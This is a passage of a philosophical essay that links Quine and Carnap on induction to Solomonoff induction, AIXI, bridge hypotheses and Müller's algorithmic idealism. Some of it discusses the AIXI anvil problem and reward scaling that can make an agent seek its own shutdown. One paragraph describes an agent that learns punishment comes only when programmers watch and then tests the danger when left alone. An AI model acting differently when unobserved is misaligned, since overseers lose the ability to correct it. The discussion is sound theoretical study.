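Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. They compare his prior to the axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. Quine's 1969 essay opens with a similar comparison between the foundations of mathematics and the theory of knowledge, but he argued that reducing mathematics to set theory does not explain how mathematical certainty is possible, because the axioms are less obvious than most of the theorems derived from them. If the parallel holds, a universal prior would organize inductive reasoning without justifying it.

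Quine's main argument against Carnap concerns translation. He thought that even after philosophers gave up on certainty, reconstruction would have one advantage over psychology if it could translate every sentence about bodies into terms of observation, logic and sets. Scientists could then in principle do without the concept of a body, and nobody could object to it as a mysterious extra. Psychologists cannot provide such translations, because children do not learn words for bodies by definition from an earlier language of sensation.

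The *Aufbau* did not provide them either, and by 1936 Carnap had settled for something weaker. Take the standard example of "soluble": if something is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This partly explains the word but implies nothing about a sugar lump that never gets wet, so it does not show how to eliminate "soluble" from every sentence. Quine thought this concession removed the last advantage of reconstruction. He thought it better to discover how people actually develop and learn science than to "fabricate a fictitious structure to a similar effect".

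The argument from failed translation concerns how to define talk of bodies, however, whereas inductive logic concerns how to justify beliefs about them. Carnap's formula gives the probability that a third ball will be red after two red ones, but it does not define "red" or "ball" in terms of experience, and nobody proposed a prior as a translation. On justification, Quine said only that he did not see that philosophers were "farther along today than where Hume left us". He wrote this nearly two decades after Carnap's main book on inductive logic and about five years after Solomonoff's paper, but the essay discusses neither.

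A critic of formal priors can still extend the argument. Quine recommended psychology over any reconstruction that links science to experience explicitly but "short of translation", and a prior with an updating rule fits that description. Whether his recommendation is good depends on what the prior is for. Carnap wrote in *Inductive Logic and Science* that inductive logic merely aims to explicate common ways of reasoning, which means replacing a loose practice with an exact version. Psychologists could take over part of that task, since they can find out how people commonly reason. But they would not replace an engineer, who needs more than an account of how people reason.

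It is also unfair to treat Carnap's inductive logic as a first philosophy, because his views on justifying induction are compatible with Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. In a 1957 letter to the philosopher Carl Hempel, which French quotes, Carnap says that nobody can justify inductive reasoning on a non-inductive basis. He aimed only to help people who already reason inductively do so more consistently. In a manuscript from the same year, he wrote that no one can prove an inductive axiom to "an inductively blind man", and that rational grounds alone probably cannot settle which method to choose.

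Carnap and Quine still disagreed about what kind of truth inductive logic contains. Carnap held that its statements are analytic, meaning true by virtue of their concepts, whatever the facts are. Quine saw no sharp line between analytic and factual truths, so for him the claim that some prior is rational would be as open to scientific revision as any other claim. A programmer who adopts a prior because it seems likely to work need not take a side in this dispute, so a naturalized reasoner could use Carnap's mathematics without his philosophy of logic.

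Quine left some room for this mathematics. After handing epistemology over to psychology, he added that the new study could include something like the old reconstruction, as far as it was practicable. He thought such "imaginative constructions" could give hints about actual psychological processes, much as mechanical simulations can. A Quinean can therefore use formal models of learning, but Quine wanted them to suggest how people already think. Carnap had a different purpose in 1962, when he imagined a robot to help him find rules that people ought to follow.

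A prior can serve Quine's project as a hypothesis about how people learn. An experimenter could show people two red balls from an unfamiliar collection and ask how confident they are that the next will be red. Answers near 3/4 would suggest that people learn somewhat as the equal-count prior does, and answers near 1/2 would count against that hypothesis. Either result would contribute to naturalized epistemology as Quine described it, but MIRI's researchers would still have to decide whether a machine should reason in the same way.

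## The case for a first-person starting point

Carnap's and Solomonoff's reasoners both start from their own data, which Bensinger considered the main source of the problem. A defender can reply that a reasoner that predicts its own data well enough has already learned everything about the physical world that could affect it, including the relevant facts about its own hardware. Even Quine held that sensory stimulation is the only evidence anyone has. If this reply succeeds, Solomonoff's theory needs no Quinean correction.

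### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The defender's main support is a theorem about Solomonoff induction. Suppose that some process produces bits one at a time, and that μ(*b* | *x*) is its true probability of producing the bit *b* after the string *x*. The reasoner does not know μ and predicts with Solomonoff's *M* instead. The theorem requires μ to be computable, which means that some program can calculate its probabilities as accurately as anyone likes. Under that condition, with μ-probability 1,

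$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \left| M(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) - \mu(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) \right| = 0$$

so the reasoner's predictions come to match the true probabilities. "With probability 1" leaves room for freak sequences, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever. *M* would become nearly certain of heads, while the true probability stayed at 1/2.

The proof depends on domination, a property defined in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. *M* dominates μ if *M* gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. *M* dominates every computable μ because μ is part of the mixture that makes up *M*. The fraction is about 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. This limits how much worse than μ *M* can predict in total, so its excess error must shrink toward zero.

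Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a bound that makes this allowance exact. The expected squared errors over an endless sequence sum to at most K(μ) × ln 2, which is about 693 for a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down. The reasoner should therefore expect to be off by 0.1 or more at most 69,300 times. If the sequence is deterministic, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of its complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that switching to a different universal computer changes the number of errors only by a constant.

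A physical world satisfies the condition if its laws are computable, in the sense that an algorithm can work out the probabilities of the possible outcomes of any experiment that someone can describe. Quantum mechanics is no obstacle, since what it predicts about observations is also a set of probabilities. Imagine a camera that films Times Square and adds each picture to a hard disk without erasing anything. If the laws are computable and the encoding of the pictures is too, then so are the probabilities of every possible recording. The camera's lens and wiring are part of the process that produces the bits, so the reasoner does not need a separate theory of them. (The condition fails for a world that contains the ideal predictor itself, because the predictor is not computable.)

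Bensinger presents a version of this defence in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented advocate of AIXI. Xia proposes a scanner that reports the state of each of the machine's transistors as a 0 or a 1. The machine would then learn how its hardware works the same way it learns anything else, by finding short programs that predict the reports. If the best of these programs describes a physical world with a computer in it, that program will gain weight without the machine needing a built-in commitment to physicalism.

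### An external world derived from induction

Markus Müller, a physicist at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, goes much further than this defence requires. *Law without law* (2019) replaces the assumption of an external world with the single postulate that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), based on a paper in *Foundations of Physics*, develops this into a general framework.

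His motive is that people cannot always use physics to work out what to expect. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him and run him as a simulation after his death. The patient asks whether he will wake up in the computer. His doctor knows that there is a body now and will be a running program later, but these facts don't answer the question. Cosmologists have a similar problem with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form from random fluctuations, with false memories. In a model of a very large universe, they may vastly outnumber ordinary brains, but that count alone doesn't imply that anyone should expect to be one.

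Müller starts from the "self state", the whole pattern of information in an observer at one moment, whether or not the observer is aware of it. His first postulate is that everything there is to say about an observer at that moment, including its past and future, depends on this pattern alone. The second is that each possible next state has the objective chance that a universal method of induction would give it. For example, an insect walking off the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, even though it cannot calculate probabilities and may have no beliefs. In his simplest version, the "bit model", a self state is a string of bits *x* that grows one bit at a time, and the chance that the next bit is *b* is *M*(*b* | *x*), rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 sum to 1.

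Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a lawful process generates the bits and shows that induction will come to match it. Müller starts from induction instead and recovers the lawful process with a result he calls "inverse Solomonoff induction". If the bits follow *M* itself, then for any computable μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^−K(μ). Roughly, this is because *M* is a weighted mixture of processes, so drawing bits from it is like picking a process according to its weight and then letting that process produce the bits. If the process picked is μ, Solomonoff's theorem applies.

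From then on, the observer's experience unfolds as if the computation behind μ were producing it. That computation starts from a simple state, follows short rules and contains much more than the observer's string. Müller therefore thinks it can serve as an external world, in which a falling brick explains a pain in the foot. Experience in such a world can still be complex, because a short program with access to random bits can produce a long, incompressible record of coin tosses.

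The result gives only a minimum probability, 2^−K(μ), for each world taken separately. The minimum for a world with a 100-bit description is about a thousand times that for a world with a 110-bit description, which is a reason to expect a simpler world over a more complicated one. But the larger minimum is still less than one in 10^30, and the description has to cover the observer's place in the world as well as the laws. The result therefore does not by itself establish how likely an observer is to end up in a world about as simple as ours.

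Müller acknowledges another limit, which is that nothing is ever forgotten in the bit model, because each state contains all the earlier ones. He is still looking for a version that allows forgetting and keeps the theorems. He also acknowledges that observers share a world only when their self states contain enough information to infer that world's laws by induction. His example of how this can fail is Charlie, a simulated person whose world you have been watching on a computer. You add a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside Charlie's house, and the Charlie on your screen will soon be astonished. But Charlie's self state had not changed when you intervened, so by Müller's postulates Charlie will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. The figure on the screen now represents someone else, whom Müller calls a "probabilistic changeling".

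Most physicalists would take Charlie's case as a reason to reject the postulates. Müller replies that the case is consistent, though very counterintuitive, and that the theory's success in ordinary physics should increase our trust in what it implies about exotic cases. That success is weak support, because it comes from Solomonoff induction's agreement with physics, and a physicalist can use Solomonoff induction too. But the convergence theorem needs neither of Müller's postulates, so a defender of first-person induction can still rely on it.

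### The anvil problem

In Müller's bit model, there is always another bit, so he lists "subjective immortality" among the phenomena his theory suggests. He later argued that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the experience of the people in it. He withholds any definite claim about death until he has a model that allows forgetting.

Bensinger thought the same feature would make a machine dangerous to itself. Suppose someone builds AIXI, rewards it for scientific discoveries and eventually lets it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses allows for the possibility that its data could end.

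Bensinger objected to the obvious repair, which is to admit programs that halt. An instruction to halt takes extra bits, Bensinger argued, and a machine that is still running has no observations that favour such an instruction. If a program that continues after the anvil hits is 5 bits shorter than one that halts there, it starts with 32 times the weight. Both have predicted the past equally well, so the shorter program keeps that advantage until impact. To convey how halting looks from the inside, Bensinger asks the reader to imagine a morning of freak toaster accidents. However bad they were, few people would conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

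Xia also suggests that the programmers could train AIXI by punishing it a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the programmers, and would learn that the punishments come only when someone has a hand near the button. When left alone, it would have reason to test whether the edge is still unpleasant. This training also protects AIXI only from dangers that the programmers recognize.

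### What the specialists answered

Bensinger published anonymous comments on his posts from three AIXI specialists. One denied that there is any real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward. AIXI already considers every computable stream of that kind. Another pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses include programs with finite output, which either halt or run forever without printing anything more, and that one can interpret these as a belief in death.

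In the earlier example of two programs, the 10-bit program, which predicts a 0 next, had 8/9 of the weight, and the 13-bit program had the other 1/9. Suppose the longer program now stops producing output. *M* gives a probability of 8/9 to the next bit being 0 and 0 to its being 1, so 1/9 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret such a shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward will act exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. This confirms the specialist's point about endless black, provided the fixed reward is 0.

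Under this equivalence, whether an agent seeks or avoids death can depend on how its rewards are scaled. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome. If the programmers subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it. With ordinary probabilities that sum to 1, the same shift would not change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat the shortfall as total ignorance as to treat it as death. In the example, the probability of a 0 could then be anywhere from 8/9 to 1. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore represent the end of its data, contrary to Bensinger's original complaint, but the mathematics does not identify that end with a crushed computer.

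Bensinger's argument about program length is also weaker than it looks. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called Cyan doubted that the programs with false expectations about the anvil would be the shorter ones. Suppose a program simulates a physical world and reads its output from a sensor in that world. Once the anvil has crushed the sensor, the program will read whatever the wreckage contains, which may well be an unchanging blank. It would need extra instructions to keep producing a picture. Another reader objected that every successful program has to single out the machine anyway, since that is where it gets its output. That is true, but a program can single out a sensor without exempting it from physics. The argument therefore works much less well against programs that model the physical world than against programs that merely extend a pattern of pixels.

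It is harder to say whether AIXI would give its own destruction a reasonable probability. The specialist who mentioned finite programs put the initial probability of dying at step *t* at about 2^−K(*t*), where K(*t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number *t*. He thought that suitable experience might raise it arbitrarily close to 1, and said that this deserved a formal proof or disproof. Two years later, Martin and colleagues showed that survival lowers the estimate. Any risky environment has a safe twin that matches it in everything except death, and the agent cannot learn from its own death, the only event that could count in favour of the risky one. Suppose that the true risk is 10% per step and that the agent starts out giving the two environments equal probability. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the risky one by 0.9. After 22 steps, the agent gives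 the risky environment a probability of about 9% and puts its own risk of dying at the next step at under 1%.

Martin and colleagues prove that along the path AIXI takes, its estimated risk of death goes to zero whatever the true risk. Off that path, its estimate may remain high. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe. The convergence theorem covers only the data that arrive, so it doesn't help with a decision about an anvil, which depends on what would follow from an action the agent has never tried. One specialist complained that the discussion had confused guarantees for prediction with claims about AIXI, which also acts. Another noted that agents like AIXI eventually stop exploring, and that in some computable environments they never come to act optimally.

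The specialists also replied that any learner can make a fatal mistake before it knows better. Cyan agreed and said his own children would have been killed or maimed long ago without their parents' supervision. Bensinger accepted the comparison but asked whether AIXI would ever outgrow this vulnerability. If it eventually arrived at a conception of death, he wrote, his criticism would be "very wrong". One specialist expected it to, as children do when they learn that a third-person model of the world is more useful than an egocentric one. Hutter apparently agrees. According to Cole Wyeth, who had discussed the problem with him, Hutter thinks AIXI would watch its own actions through its camera and learn to model nearly all its hardware, so the anvil problem would not matter in practice.

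Nobody has proved that this would be enough. Bensinger's physicalist has an advantage because it considers itself one machine among many and can learn from seeing others destroyed. AIXI can also see them destroyed, and a program that treats all machines alike will predict that AIXI's camera is just as fragile. But another program can make the same predictions about the other machines while treating the one that supplies AIXI's data as safe. No observation that AIXI survives to make can count against this exception, so only the prior can. Solomonoff's prior penalizes the exception only by the extra bits needed to write it down, if there are any.

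Bensinger's physicalism is therefore best understood as a proposal about which prior to give machines that must act among things that could destroy them. The theory of induction does not depend on physicalism, because the convergence theorem requires a computable source of data but holds whether the learner is a physical object, a Cartesian mind or one of Müller's self states.

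## What each project keeps of sensory evidence

A reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction has only its own data to go on, so the data look like a foundation for everything it believes. Quine is well known for denying that science has a foundation in sense experience, and Bensinger wanted machines to treat their data as physical events like any others. It is tempting to say that they rejected the same doctrine. But the idea of a sensory foundation combines three claims:

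- Experience gives certainty, which science can inherit.
- Every statement about bodies translates into statements about experience.
- All evidence about the world arrives through the senses.

These claims can come apart. In 1928 Carnap was still working on the translation, although he no longer hoped for certainty.

### What Quine dropped and what he kept

In his 1969 essay, Quine gave up the first two claims, certainty and translation, but he called two others unassailable. One is that "whatever evidence there is for science is sensory evidence". The other is that people ultimately learn the meanings of words from sensory evidence.

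Quine changed what counts as sensory evidence. Earlier empiricists meant something a person is aware of, which led to disputes about what people are aware of first. The Gestalt psychologists, for example, held that people perceive organized wholes rather than assembling them from separate sensations. Quine thought such disputes mattered only while philosophers were trying to justify beliefs by reasons a person could review. Once they gave that up, he thought, they could count whatever strikes the receptors as the input, whether or not anyone notices it.

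Stimulation in this sense can't serve as a premise. People are unaware of what happens at their nerve endings and so can't infer anything from it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its article on Quine's philosophy of science. Quine therefore also needed an account of the sentences in which people state their evidence.

### Observation sentences

Around 1932 the Vienna Circle argued about what observation sentences should look like. Some members wanted reports of sense impressions. Others wanted simple statements about things, such as "A red cube is standing on the table". Neurath wanted the observer included, as in "Otto now sees a red cube on the table". Quine saw no objective way to settle the argument in those terms, so he looked for a test based on how people use language.

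Quine defined an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when given the same present stimulation. Speakers' verdicts on "It's raining" depend almost entirely on what they can see and hear at the time, while their verdicts on "The rain will ruin the harvest" also depend on what they know about farming. No verdict depends on present stimulation alone, because speakers had to learn the language. Quine considered a definition that allowed verdicts to depend on present stimulation and only the stored information that goes into understanding the sentence. That would require the sharp line between analytic and factual truths that he rejected, so he used agreement among speakers instead.

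By this test, observation sentences are usually about bodies, because bodies are what several people can check together. Quine thought it ironic that philosophers had wanted observations to be a public test of scientific hypotheses but described them as private sensations.

Quine also used the definition to answer the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who argued that observation depends on what the observer already knows. For example, a physicist sees an X-ray tube where a beginner sees a glass and metal instrument full of wires. Quine replied that what counts as an observation sentence depends on the size of the community. "That's an X-ray tube" may qualify among physicists but not among English speakers in general. He thought including all or nearly all speakers would provide an absolute standard.

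### Why theories meet experience in groups

Most sentences are not observation sentences. Quine's account of how evidence bears on them is called holism. It starts from a point of logic that he credited to the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a new planet will appear at a certain place tonight. The prediction relies on a claim about the planet's orbit, the theory of gravity and an assumption that the telescope works. If the planet does not appear, at least one of the three is false, but the astronomer cannot tell which from that observation alone, and can keep the claim about the orbit by concluding that the telescope is faulty.

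In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) had concluded from this that statements about the external world face experience "only as a corporate body". Anyone willing to make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs can hold on to any statement. A person could keep even a simple statement about what is in front of them by pleading hallucination or amending a law of logic.

People usually change few of their beliefs to accommodate a new experience. Quine imagined experiences that would lead us to give up the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and little else. He attributed this to our natural tendency to disturb the whole system of beliefs as little as possible. He also wrote that we seek simple laws for the system as a whole. But he measured neither simplicity nor disturbance, and he did not say how much disturbance a given gain in simplicity would justify. In the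 same essay he admitted that he found it baffling to look for an explicit theory of confirmation, apart from ready-made examples about black and white balls in an urn.

Holism is also why Quine thought single statements about bodies can't be translated into experience. In 1969 he made an exception for observation sentences, each of which has its own empirical content. This exception fits awkwardly with his earlier remark about hallucination, but the two are compatible if stimulation settles a speaker's verdict at the time and the community can overrule it later.

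The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further refinement in Quine's later work. "It's raining" is true on some occasions and false on others, but what a theory implies should always be true. Quine therefore joined observation sentences in pairs, as in "Where there is smoke, there is fire", and called the results observation categoricals. A theory implies many of these, and a scientist tests the theory by producing the first condition and watching for the second. No collection of observation categoricals implies a theory, so more than one theory may fit all the evidence.

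### Cai's tiles and colours

Bensinger's imaginary machine Cai, which later acquired the goal of turning tiles grey, first appeared in a puzzle about colours. Cai has received four strings of data. With C for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta, they are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and the task is to predict the next one. Cai starts with the belief that it is a black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. The other tiles are white, grey or black, and they change from moment to moment according to fixed laws, which makes the grid a cellular automaton. (Cai's "beliefs" are a shorthand: it weights predictions and chooses actions as it would if it held them.)

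Only the four tiles that share an edge with Cai can affect it directly. Cai therefore guesses that the colours in each string correspond to its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. It still has to work out the laws of the grid and which colour each shade of tile produces. A claim about which colour goes with which shade is a bridge hypothesis, meaning an uncertain, revisable claim that links an agent's data to the physical states it posits. Bensinger gives two combinations of laws and bridge:

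| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How tiles change | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Nothing else changes. |
| How tiles look to Cai | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. |

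Under Hypothesis A, the top row of the grid is now white, white, grey. Cai has a white tile on each side, and the bottom row is black. Cai therefore borders black to the south and white in the other three directions, which gives the latest string, CYYY.

At the next step, the tile to the north is between a white tile and a grey one, so it turns black. The grey tile in the corner swaps with the white tile below it, which puts a grey tile to Cai's east. Cai stays black because it touches a third white tile. Cai's neighbours are now black, white, black and grey, and Hypothesis A predicts CYCM.

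Under Hypothesis B, the northern cyan appears because a grey tile moves in, and grey looks cyan from that direction. No tile there ever turns black. Bensinger presents both hypotheses as fitting the data so far, though they predict different colours later. Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than Hypothesis B but more complex physics.

This is holism on a small scale. The laws of the grid imply that a tile will turn black, and the bridge in Hypothesis A implies that black looks cyan. Cai needs both to predict cyan from the north. If yellow arrives instead, Cai can change either the law or the bridge. Hypothesis B is similar to pleading hallucination, since it keeps a very simple law by supposing that Cai's view to the north is unreliable.

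Bensinger therefore gave up translation, as Quine had. Neither hypothesis defines "black tile" in terms of colours. In this respect a bridge hypothesis resembles the undefined step in Carnap's *Aufbau* that assigns colours to points in space and time.

Quine reached this position through holism, whereas Bensinger argued that an agent's theory and its data come in different formats. The theory might be about atoms while the data are patches of red and green, so the agent needs a link before it can compare them. That argument would apply even if every statement about bodies had its own separate consequences for experience. Because the arguments differ, the two projects' shared rejection of translation is weak evidence that one took it from the other.

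### What an adjustment costs

Quine let scientists judge whether to revise a law or dismiss an observation as a hallucination, but a machine needs a rule for making that choice. Solomonoff's weighting supplies one by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each additional bit it contains.

Suppose Hypothesis A uses 20 bits to describe its physics and 5 to describe its bridge, while Hypothesis B uses 12 and 15. (These lengths are invented.) If every bit counts equally, A totals 25 bits and B totals 27, so A starts out 2² = 4 times as probable as B. The odds stay at 4 to 1 as long as both predict the data equally well.

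Now suppose that a bit of bridge costs only half as much as a bit of physics. A's total falls to 20 + 2.5 = 22.5, and B's falls to 12 + 7.5 = 19.5. B is now ahead by 3 bits, or 8 to 1. Cai has seen the same colours in both cases, and only the programmers' choice of price has changed. If a bit of bridge costs *w* times as much as a bit of physics, the odds on A against B are

$$\frac{2^{-(20+5w)}}{2^{-(12+15w)}} = 2^{10w-8}$$

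The hypotheses tie at *w* = 0.8. Above that price Cai favours the complicated laws, and below it the complicated bridge.

Cai reaches absurd conclusions about the world if the penalty for complexity in bridges is too small or too large. With almost no penalty, Cai can adopt a trivial physics and let the bridge account for all of its experience. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, in which each atom has its own link to some complex experience. With an extremely large penalty, Cai favors the simplest link, which is that things exist exactly when the agent experiences them. The physical world then becomes a collection of objects shaped like the agent's own mental states. This is close to Hume's view that an apple is only people's impressions of it.

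Solomonoff induction automatically penalizes every bit of a program equally, which may seem the natural compromise. A program that simulates a grid also needs instructions for turning tiles into colours, and the program's length includes both. Bensinger did not consider the matter settled. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a sequel to his first post on naturalized induction, he called it risky to draw a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses, partly because programmers might set the wrong penalty for one relative to the other. One reader replied with a formalism without this division, in which the machine has an innate model of reality that already contains bridging rules.

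This scheme is cruder than Quine's description of scientists in one respect, because it favors simple hypotheses but gives no extra weight to those that preserve old beliefs. Suppose the hypotheses allowed for some noise, and new data were 16 times as probable on B as on A. Odds of 4 to 1 for A would become 4 to 1 for B, even if Cai had to give up most of what it believed about the grid. Quine's scientist would first look for a revision that kept more of those beliefs.

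The choice between hypotheses affects Cai's actions as well as its predictions. Suppose Cai wants grey tiles and receives cyan from the north. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile is black and needs converting, but under Hypothesis B it may already be grey. If B were revised to predict the same colours as A forever, no observation could change the odds between them, and Cai's treatment of the tile would depend on how much prior probability a hypothesis loses for including a bridge. Quine considered theories that agree on all possible observations, but he thought it an open question whether any such pair would differ by more than a swap of words, such as "molecule" for "electron".

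### Why data and hypotheses stay separate

Bensinger concluded in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that a machine could stop believing in a basic division between sensation and world but still have good reason to represent them separately. He was considering a physicalist's possible hope that bridges are temporary. If Cai is a physical object, its sensations are physical states, so it might seem to need only one kind of description once it fully understands its own hardware.

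Bensinger's main reason is that learning from experience needs one process that produces updates and another that undergoes them. Without hypotheses, Cai would see colours but never expect any. Without incoming data, its beliefs about the grid would stay fixed. If it had both but no bridge between them, no colour it saw would count for or against any claim about tiles. He also argued that the unity of the world does not require a single way of representing it.

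A machine that fully knew its own hardware would still need a bridge hypothesis, though a simpler one. It might examine itself under a microscope and find transistors with two possible voltages, but it would then have to work out whether a positive voltage corresponds to an internal 1 or an internal 0.

Programmers could try to build in the correct bridge hypothesis, which links the machine's perceptions to physics, as an axiom. Bensinger objected that programmers are not certain themselves how those perceptions arise from physics, and that preventing the machine from revising their assumption would not make it correct. A fixed bridge hypothesis would also become false if the hardware changed. Bensinger knew of one possible way to avoid bridge hypotheses altogether, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance how to respond to every possible input instead of revising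 its hypotheses as data arrive. He said he did not understand the theory well enough to tell whether it solved the problem.

Bensinger described the goal as combining the dualist's useful distinction between map and territory with the view that there is only one world. Quine's distinction between stimulation and theory serves part of the same purpose. He too regarded both as physical, but he did not need to specify a separate format for each.

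### Private data and public observations

Cai's colours are not observation sentences in Quine's sense, because those require witnesses of the same scene to agree. If a second machine of the same kind had cyan and magenta swapped in its wiring, one machine would record cyan and the other magenta when both faced a black tile. Both could learn to report "black tile" if someone corrected their answers, and that report would meet the requirement of agreement.

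People are in a similar position. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine noticed that two people who say "rabbit" share the rabbit but not their nerve endings, and that the stimulation may be quite different in each. He explained their agreement by standards of similarity that are partly innate and match from one person to the next. Cai has no fellow speakers, so it has to start from colours in a format of its own. In this respect its data are more like the sense data Quine rejected than the public observations he replaced them with. They differ from sense data in that Bensinger expected Cai to discover that its colours are also states of its hardware.

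The claim that all evidence is sensory carries over almost unchanged from Quine to naturalized induction, provided that "sensory" covers an agent's perception of itself. Bensinger allowed a machine to learn from anything it can detect internally, including how much memory it is using, which is evidence that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. Quine had already included some bodily sensations in a late description of our contact with the world, where he added "the strain of walking uphill" to the rays and particles that strike our surfaces. But empiricists held that all evidence is sensory long before Quine, and Solomonoff's theory has a version of the claim built in, so this agreement doesn't show any special debt to Quine.

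Quine's companion claim about meaning does not apply to Cai. Children learn what "rabbit" means from people who use the word when rabbits are present, but nobody teaches Cai what "white tile" means, because its programmers supply the format it uses to describe the grid.

This difference affects how an objection by the philosopher Donald Davidson applies. As Greimann (2005) explains, Davidson argued in 1990 that Quine's account of meaning lets radical scepticism back in. If sensory impressions alone fixed the meaning of a speaker's sentences, a linguist could interpret the speaker correctly and still conclude that most of the speaker's beliefs were false. Davidson proposed that meaning depends instead on the distant things speakers talk about.

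Cai can't use that remedy because it has no teacher and no shared objects to fix the meaning of its hypotheses. It could be wrong about nearly everything beyond its sensors. Bensinger accepts this possibility and assigns it a probability, which is why the apricot universe must have a low prior probability.

### Whether the data themselves are certain

Both projects deny that experience can make science certain. Cai may be wrong about every tile in the grid, however many colours it has seen. But most Bayesian reasoners still treat their data as certain. In Bensinger's example, Alice treats the bits on her work tape "as though they were certain". *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes this as a general feature of Bayesian updating, in which learning a piece of evidence *E* sets its probability to 1.

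Once there, it stays there. If *E* has probability 1, then "*F* but not *E*" has probability 0 for every *F*. So for any later evidence *F* to which the reasoner gave some probability,

$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{P(E \wedge F)}{P(F)} = 1$$

A bridge hypothesis lets Cai doubt what a colour corresponds to, but not that it perceived that colour. For example, Cai can decide that the northern tile behind its third string was grey rather than black, but not that the string was really CYYM and it misread the third colour.

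Something could alter a physical machine's memory, so the machine could be wrong to take "cyan arrived" as certain. One remedy is to take as certain only "my memory now contains cyan". The machine can then consider how the cyan might have got there, and give tampering a probability as one of the possible explanations.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more thorough change. *Radical probabilism*, his name for the view, *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes as opposed to foundations: it denies both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that people may change their beliefs only by learning certainties. In the rule named after him, experience can raise the probability of *E* to some value *q* below 1. If the experience leaves unchanged how probable *H* would be given *E* or given its absence, the new probability of *H* is

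$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

Suppose Cai gives a hypothesis about the grid a probability of 0.9 if the third colour was cyan and 0.2 if it was not. If Cai were certain that the colour was cyan, the hypothesis would have a probability of 0.9. If Cai's memory is unreliable and *q*, the probability that the colour was cyan, is only 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Later evidence can still lower *q*, so the record can be revised like Cai's other beliefs.

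Jeffrey's rule is closer than Alice's rule to Quine's view that no statement is immune to revision. An engineer might still prefer to treat data as certain and use lower-level checks, such as running the same computation twice, to catch memory errors. Jeffrey's rule also doesn't specify where the 0.8 comes from. Some part of the machine has to turn a signal into that number, and unless the machine also has hypotheses about that part, it cannot check whether the number should have been 0.6.

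## Finding the reasoner inside a description of the world

Each of Cai's hypotheses had two parts, the laws of the grid and a bridge from the grid's tiles to Cai's colours. Some researchers want to drop the bridge and use hypotheses that describe the world from nobody's point of view, with no separate rules for turning the world's states into an agent's data. An agent then has to find itself in the description before it can test the hypothesis.

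### The covered camera

Vanessa Kosoy argues for such hypotheses in her interview with Filan by imagining an AI that learns about the world through a camera, until someone throws a towel over the lens and every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds only while some pixel is lit, and that a constant of nature changes once they are all black. A physicist would dismiss this immediately, because nothing in physics gives one camera any special importance.

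A Cartesian agent such as AIXI can't so easily dismiss the idea that the laws of physics change when its camera is covered. A program that simulates the world and prints the camera's pixels needs only a few more instructions to check whether the pixels are all black and switch to different laws if they are. If those instructions take 15 bits (an invented figure), the longer program starts with 1/32,768 of the ordinary program's weight. It keeps that share as long as at least one pixel is lit, because both programs make the same predictions. There are also many such programs, with different patterns of pixels and different changes of law. But an exception to physics written in terms of particles should take far more than 15 bits, because a covered camera is very complicated to describe that way.

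Kosoy and Appel trace the problem to the bridge, which they think probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. Occam's razor favours physics because its laws are simple, but the laws and the bridge together are not. They add that an agent reasoning this way would at first consider itself about as likely to be a clump of dust as a robot, since the bridge would take about as many bits to describe in either case.

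A defender of Solomonoff induction can reply that a long bridge causes a predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent that acts may make many more. In their example, an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. If the password has 20 binary digits, the agent may need about a million attempts, whereas a predictor that sees the digits one at a time makes at most 20 mistakes. They have not shown that a real machine's bridge would cause it to make so many mistakes.

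### What an exact statement of the problem needs

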